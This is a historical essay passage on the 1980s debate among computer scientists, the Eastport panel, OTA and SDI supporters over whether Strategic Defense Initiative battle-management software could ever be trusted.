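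Parnas had taken his requirement from Reagan's call to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". A defence that lets through 99 warheads, or even 9, does not meet that requirement. As Parnas argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), an untrustworthy defence would not allow the United States to abandon deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate.

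The panel's members described a more modest goal in their introduction. They did not expect the first deployments, in the 1990s, to be "near-perfect". The main value of these deployments would be in stopping enough warheads to make the Soviet Union less certain how an attack would turn out. Even the defence of 2000 to 2010 would only have to keep Soviet planners from being reasonably sure of success. A defence that let through 900 of 9,000 warheads might meet that standard, but the result would still be a catastrophe for the people below.

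According to Caulkins, Parnas objected to this goal too. He argued that Americans would not trust the defence, so they would keep relying on their offensive weapons as though it did not exist. The Soviet Union would have to assume that it did work, and would make decisions on that basis that were bad for the United States. Parnas's experience as a software engineer supports his argument about testing but not this one, which is about strategy.

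The difference over goals became public in *Science* in 1986, after the magazine ran an article by the journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop. Parnas replied with a letter, *Star Wars Software* (1986), in the issue of 25 July. Herbert Lin, who had published his own doubts in Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, also wrote a letter, in which he was concerned about "deterrence as the primary goal". Cohen and Seitz (1986) answered irritably, also under the heading *Star Wars Software*, that Lin and Parnas, "each according to his own crusade", were responding to neither Waldrop nor the Eastport report. They said that the report used the word "deterrence" only three times, once in a quotation from the White House and twice about offensive weapons, and that it had not been the panel's job to propose national policy.

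Their count is about right, if it includes one "deterrent". But one of the uses they say is about offensive weapons comes in a sentence saying that the defence would free the United States from relying solely on "offensive deterrence". The panel also described deterrence without using the word, when its members wrote that they, and not only SDIO, expected the defence to discourage an attack by making its success doubtful. Cohen and Seitz could fairly say that they had not proposed a policy, but they had assumed one that requires much less of the software than the one in Reagan's speech. They don't seem to have applied it consistently, since in their overview of the software problem they wrote that a strategic defence requires a "very high level of reliability".

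## How did other SDI supporters and the computing profession respond?

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) publicly answered Parnas five months before the panel reported. In July 1985 James Offutt, the official who had received the resignation letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current ways of writing programs would not be reliable. But he said that SDI was a research programme and that SDIO had asked Parnas and the others to look for better ways. He was convinced that computer simulations of possible attacks would allow realistic testing.

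This is a fair defence of doing the research, but it is less useful as a defence of the system. Parnas had argued that the builders would lack information about the enemy and experience of real use, and a better programming method would not provide either. Other supporters went further than Offutt and argued that engineers had already succeeded with programs at least as difficult.

### McCarthy's letter

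The artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy argued in a letter dated 31 July 1985 that SDI's opponents had no basis in computer science for predicting its failure. McCarthy (1985) cited the Fletcher Report's estimate that missile defence would need a program of 6 to 10 million instructions. He compared this with the program the telephone company AT&T had used to change over to electronic switching. He wrote that AT&T's program had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections between nodes, against an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI, and had worked well from the moment it went into operation. He also argued that programmers could check SDI's software by proving parts of it correct and by simulating battles "more stressing than a real attack".

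McCarthy's figures for the length of AT&T's telephone program look unreliable. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a file of working notes he saved three days before the date of his 31 July letter, puts the program at about 10 million instructions. The letter gives a figure five times as large, and he gave no source for either. The notes also contain a better argument that he left out of the letter: "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect."

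Nothing in McCarthy's files shows that he sent the letter or that anyone printed it. The surviving copy has a row of dots where the addressee's name should be. It ends with a short third-person biography of McCarthy, so he probably meant it for a newspaper or politicians. His notes include the Washington addresses of Senator John Warner and Representative William Dickinson.

Parnas did not base his argument on the program's length, so comparing program sizes does little to weaken it. McCarthy's remark about the telephone program's first day is a stronger objection, because if a program that large did work at once, it is a counterexample to Parnas's premise that large programs become reliable only through use.

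### The telephone network

Solomon Buchsbaum made the same comparison on 3 December 1985, when Parnas and some of his critics testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Gordon (1985) reported the hearing for the *New York Times* in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Buchsbaum, a vice-president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories who also sat on a Pentagon panel on SDI, complained that some critics demanded perfect software. He said a large system could compensate for errors, as the telephone network did: "The network as a whole is more reliable than its individual components."

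This is true of networks with spare routes if the routes fail independently. Parnas replied that people use the telephone network all the time, and that it does not have to work while an enemy is trying to make it fail. He also told the senators that his criticisms applied to decentralised designs as well as centralised ones. Danny Cohen, the chairman of the panel Parnas had left, said he expected no breakthroughs in software but thought engineers could build what SDI needed. He suggested that critics had turned to software because progress in sensors and other technologies had undercut their older objections. That may explain why some of them took up the subject, but it does not rebut their arguments about software.

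Engineers were soon arguing about the telephone network on the mailing list that produced the Arms-Discussion Digest. Barry Shein of Boston University found the comparison with SDI "hysterical". A friend who had been a software engineer at Bell in the 1970s had told him funny stories about the network's failures. She said it seemed reliable because a caller who was cut off at a payphone had no way of knowing that 25,000 other calls had dropped at once. By the time the caller redialled, a backup system was usually running. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto disagreed with another contributor who had called the network relatively simple. He thought it was far more complex than anything else people had built, and possibly more complex than SDI's battle management would ever be, but he added that the experience did not necessarily carry over.

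Shein's evidence is second-hand and anonymous, but other Bell engineers later supported it in a letter to Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, quoted the letter in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988). The engineers, who designed and maintained Bell Laboratories' switching systems, wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests. New software had about one error in every thousand lines, and testing and simulation could not find them all. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would start with about 10,000 errors. The letter contradicts McCarthy's account of a program that simply worked.

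OTA compared the telephone network and SDI on seven characteristics of systems that people have come to trust. The comparison also included SAFEGUARD, an American missile defence system of the 1970s that was never used in battle.

| Characteristic | Telephone network | SAFEGUARD | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hard use in practice | Yes | No | No |
| Working conditions that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
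| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier systems that engineers understood well | Yes | Yes | No |
| A design that is simple | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| A carefully controlled development process | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

OTA chose the characteristics on this list, and a supporter might have chosen others. Still, the list explains why Buchsbaum could be right about the telephone network without showing much about SDI. Telephone engineers can take a faulty switching centre out of service and repair it while calls go round it. If new equipment performs badly, they can put the old equipment back.

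### A divided profession

Some computer scientists were organising against nuclear weapons before SDI existed. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), the group behind the MIT debate, grew out of a mailing list that researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, started in 1981. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the group's history. CPSR's members modelled it on Physicians for Social Responsibility and used their technical expertise to support a moral position. At early meetings they argued about whether to say that military computing was wrong or only that it would not work. In public they mostly made technical arguments.

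McCarthy's complaint that critics were using their expertise for a political cause has some basis in CPSR's case. It fits Parnas less well, since he had worked for the Navy for years. Opposing SDI also carried risks. Finn and DuPont found that military money dominated American computer science in this period, and that some CPSR members lost opportunities because of its influence. Parnas had accused SDI's supporters of wanting research money, but neither his accusation nor McCarthy's helps to decide whether the software would work.

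The critics' arguments also differed. Anthony Ralston, a computer scientist, told *Science* in July 1985 that SDI's software problems "doom it to failure", because nobody in the foreseeable future would be able to write 10 million or more correct lines of code. In the draft *Statement on SDI*, McCarthy correctly replied that no principle of computer science sets such a limit. But Parnas's argument did not depend on Ralston's standard. When *IEEE Computer* published an article in 1986 on whether SDI's software could ever be free of errors, Parnas wrote in a letter, which OTA quotes, that error statistics "make excellent diversions but they do not matter". He cared about whether anyone could be confident of having found the last serious error.

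Herbert Lin of MIT held a view closer to Parnas's. In July 1985 he told reporters that the basic lesson was that "no program works the first time", and his December article in *Scientific American* appeared under a line warning that reliable software for missile defence "may be impossible". A later thesis, Adams's *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (1990), appears to draw on Lin's article for several of its examples. In one, a military communications network worked adequately in routine operation, but its performance fell sharply during an exercise when operators connected more regional centres. Adams also gives an estimate that a programmer who fixes one error has a 5 to 50 per cent chance of introducing another.

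On 30 August 1985, Parnas joined a discussion of SDI's software at the Eighth International Conference on Software Engineering, at Imperial College London. *Star Wars to Our Wars* (2007) reprints a magazine article about his visit. Supporters of SDI often compared it with the Moon landings, but Parnas replied that Apollo's engineers knew in advance how the Moon would move and faced no "decoy moons". He also said that the space shuttle had manual fallbacks and no surprise launches, and that the Manhattan Project had started from established theory. When someone accused him of negative thinking, he said that both pessimists and optimists had been wrong before. The magazine's writer called the speech "barnstorming" but left out the other speakers, so the article doesn't show what attendees as a whole thought.

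The supporters also included leading authorities on software. Frederick Brooks, whose book *The Mythical Man-Month* is a classic account of why large programming projects go wrong, told the Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why engineers could not build SDI's software "with the software engineering technology that we have today". This is hard to reconcile with his book, which says that the first version of a new kind of system is usually barely usable and that its builders should plan to throw it away. SDI's builders could throw away a version that failed in simulated battles, but they might discover other faults only in a war.

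Adams, an Air Force captain at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, charted the computer scientists' opinions. He found that they disagreed about whether the software could be reliable and trustworthy, but agreed that SDIO should settle on a specific battle-management architecture before development began and that SDIO needed a dedicated national facility for simulation and testing. At an OTA workshop in January 1987, developers of large systems had likewise agreed unanimously that nobody should start writing the software without a clear statement of what the system had to do.

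No one knows how many computer scientists took each side. OTA wrote that "many" had declared themselves unwilling to try to build trustworthy software for SDI, but it gave no count. There seems to have been no survey of the profession with a known sample, and debates and mailing lists attracted people who already had strong views.

### Congress gets its own assessment

Congress had ordered OTA's study in its spending legislation for 1986 and had asked specifically about the software. OTA delivered a classified version in August 1987. The public version did not appear until May 1988, and the Defense Department would not agree to release the last three chapters, which dealt with countermeasures and attacks on the defence itself. OTA's advisory panel included Parnas, Charles Seitz of the Eastport panel, and Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for SAFEGUARD's software. Its members did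 not have to endorse the report.

OTA's view was much closer to Parnas's than to that of his former colleagues. It judged that the defence had a "significant probability" of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. By "significant" it meant large enough to take seriously, and it gave no number. It defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to a tenth or less of the expected performance, an admittedly arbitrary threshold, so a system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would have failed catastrophically if it destroyed only 1,000. OTA thought the software might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests, and it did not expect software engineering to improve fast enough to change this in the foreseeable future.

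It also raised a problem that Parnas had barely discussed. Whenever the Soviet Union changed its missiles or decoys, the Americans might have to change their software and test it again. Experience with complex systems suggested that changes eventually introduce errors faster than programmers can remove them. Soviet planners would therefore partly control how often the software changed, and so how far Americans could trust it.

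OTA was unconvinced that a looser design would solve the problem. It noted that nobody had released the analysis behind the Eastport panel's estimate of 20 per cent more shots. It also argued that software for exchanging a little tracking information reliably is nearly as hard to build as software for exchanging a lot, because the communications procedures are much the same. This seems a serious objection to the panel's battle groups, which did share measurements. Platforms that exchanged no tracking information would avoid this difficulty, but each would have to track more objects itself and perhaps sort warheads from decoys without help. OTA did not quantify how much more dependable a looser design would be, so it had not shown that the gain would be small.

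SDIO officials disagreed, telling OTA that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. The armed forces had already deployed other systems, such as the Minuteman missile and the Navy's AEGIS ship defence, without testing them completely.

OTA's budget figures help test Offutt's claim that SDI's purpose was to find new methods. By June 1987 SDIO had spent or committed about $276 million on battle management, including contracts it expected to sign soon. OTA classed $2.5 million of this, about 1 per cent, as developing new software engineering technology. Another $4.6 million went to program verification, $3.1 million to fault tolerance (the ability to keep working when parts fail), and about $78 million to simulation. The figures exclude other agencies' spending on joint projects, but they suggest that SDIO was relying far more on simulation than on new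 ways of writing programs.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, published two replies. In the first, *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, Holmes (1988) objected to newspaper reports that the system was "likely" to fail. The directors of OTA and SDIO had written a joint letter to the press explaining that "significant probability" did not mean likelihood. Holmes was right to correct the newspapers, but he then claimed that OTA had called the chances of failure "remote", when OTA had described them as large enough to take seriously.

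Holmes also thought that critics were setting too high a standard. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the first phase of the defence to stop at least 30 per cent of Soviet warheads, and he argued that even this would save millions of lives and make an attack less attractive. OTA's worry still applies to this lower goal, because a 30 per cent defence that failed catastrophically by OTA's definition would stop 3 per cent of the warheads or fewer.

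The fuller reply was the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), by Robert Jarrell, a defence consultant. He argued that the critics had wrongly assumed that one huge program would run on a central computer. His main example was Brilliant Pebbles, a newer plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each able to find and hit a missile with little central guidance. Private estimates put the whole system's software at 700,000 lines. Jarrell also described Delta 180, an SDIO experiment of September 1986 in which a spacecraft tracked a rocket in space and destroyed it by colliding with it. Programmers wrote about a million lines of software for it in six months, and the software worked perfectly the first time.

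Delta 180 is better evidence than the telephone network, because it shows that a large program for hitting a target in space can work on its first real use. But SDIO arranged the test, and nobody was trying to deceive the interceptor. Brilliant Pebbles would certainly have been easier to program and test than the Fletcher design. But its thousands of interceptors would presumably have carried copies of the same program, so an error in recognising a Soviet decoy would have affected all of them. Jarrell was also wrong to suggest that the critics had mostly ignored decentralised designs. Parnas had criticised them at the Senate hearing, and OTA had discussed them at some length.

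Jarrell also accused the critics of a double standard, repeating the Eastport panel's comparison with America's nuclear missiles. His complaint is fairer if the defence only had to add to the missiles' deterrent effect than if it had to replace the missiles.

### Later essays, teaching and history

In 1985 Parnas had declined to pursue the moral question of whether scientists should take SDI's money, but he gave his later essay a much blunter title, *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*. *A Computer Science Reader* reprinted it in 1988 along with Ralston's essay *Star Wars*, whose subtitle is a question about the professional responsibility of computer scientists. Both men had moved from asking whether the software would work to asking how people who doubted it should behave. Other scientists were boycotting SDI research altogether. In *Discursive Choices*, the historian Rebecca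 Slayton examines their campaign as a case of scientists crossing between science and politics.

At least one teacher besides Bowyer took up the dispute. A course page at Indiana University hosts the *Communications of the ACM* reprint of Parnas's essays. Adams's thesis shows that officers at a Navy-run school were also studying the argument. Adams quotes Parnas at length on why software is less reliable than other engineering products, and writes that scientists and engineers "have a lot of ground to make up".

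Slayton has written the most directly relevant history. According to *Who Speaks for Science?*, an R&D World report of one of her talks, computer professionals had also spoken out against missile defence in the late 1960s, so Parnas was joining an older argument. The report also attributes two friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war to software bugs in the Patriot missile defence system. Patriot is much smaller than SDI would have been, and its failures show that errors can remain in missile-defence software until it is used in combat.

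In *Speaking as scientists*, Slayton compares the computer professionals with the physicists who argued about SDI. The physicists could describe much of the problem using simple systems and natural laws, and they reached some consensus. The computer professionals dealt with complex systems and with how people produce software, and they remained split between theory and practice. The quarrel between McCarthy and Parnas fits her account well. McCarthy argued from theory that no principle of computer science ruled out a reliable program, while Parnas argued from practice that engineers had never come to trust such a program without using it first.
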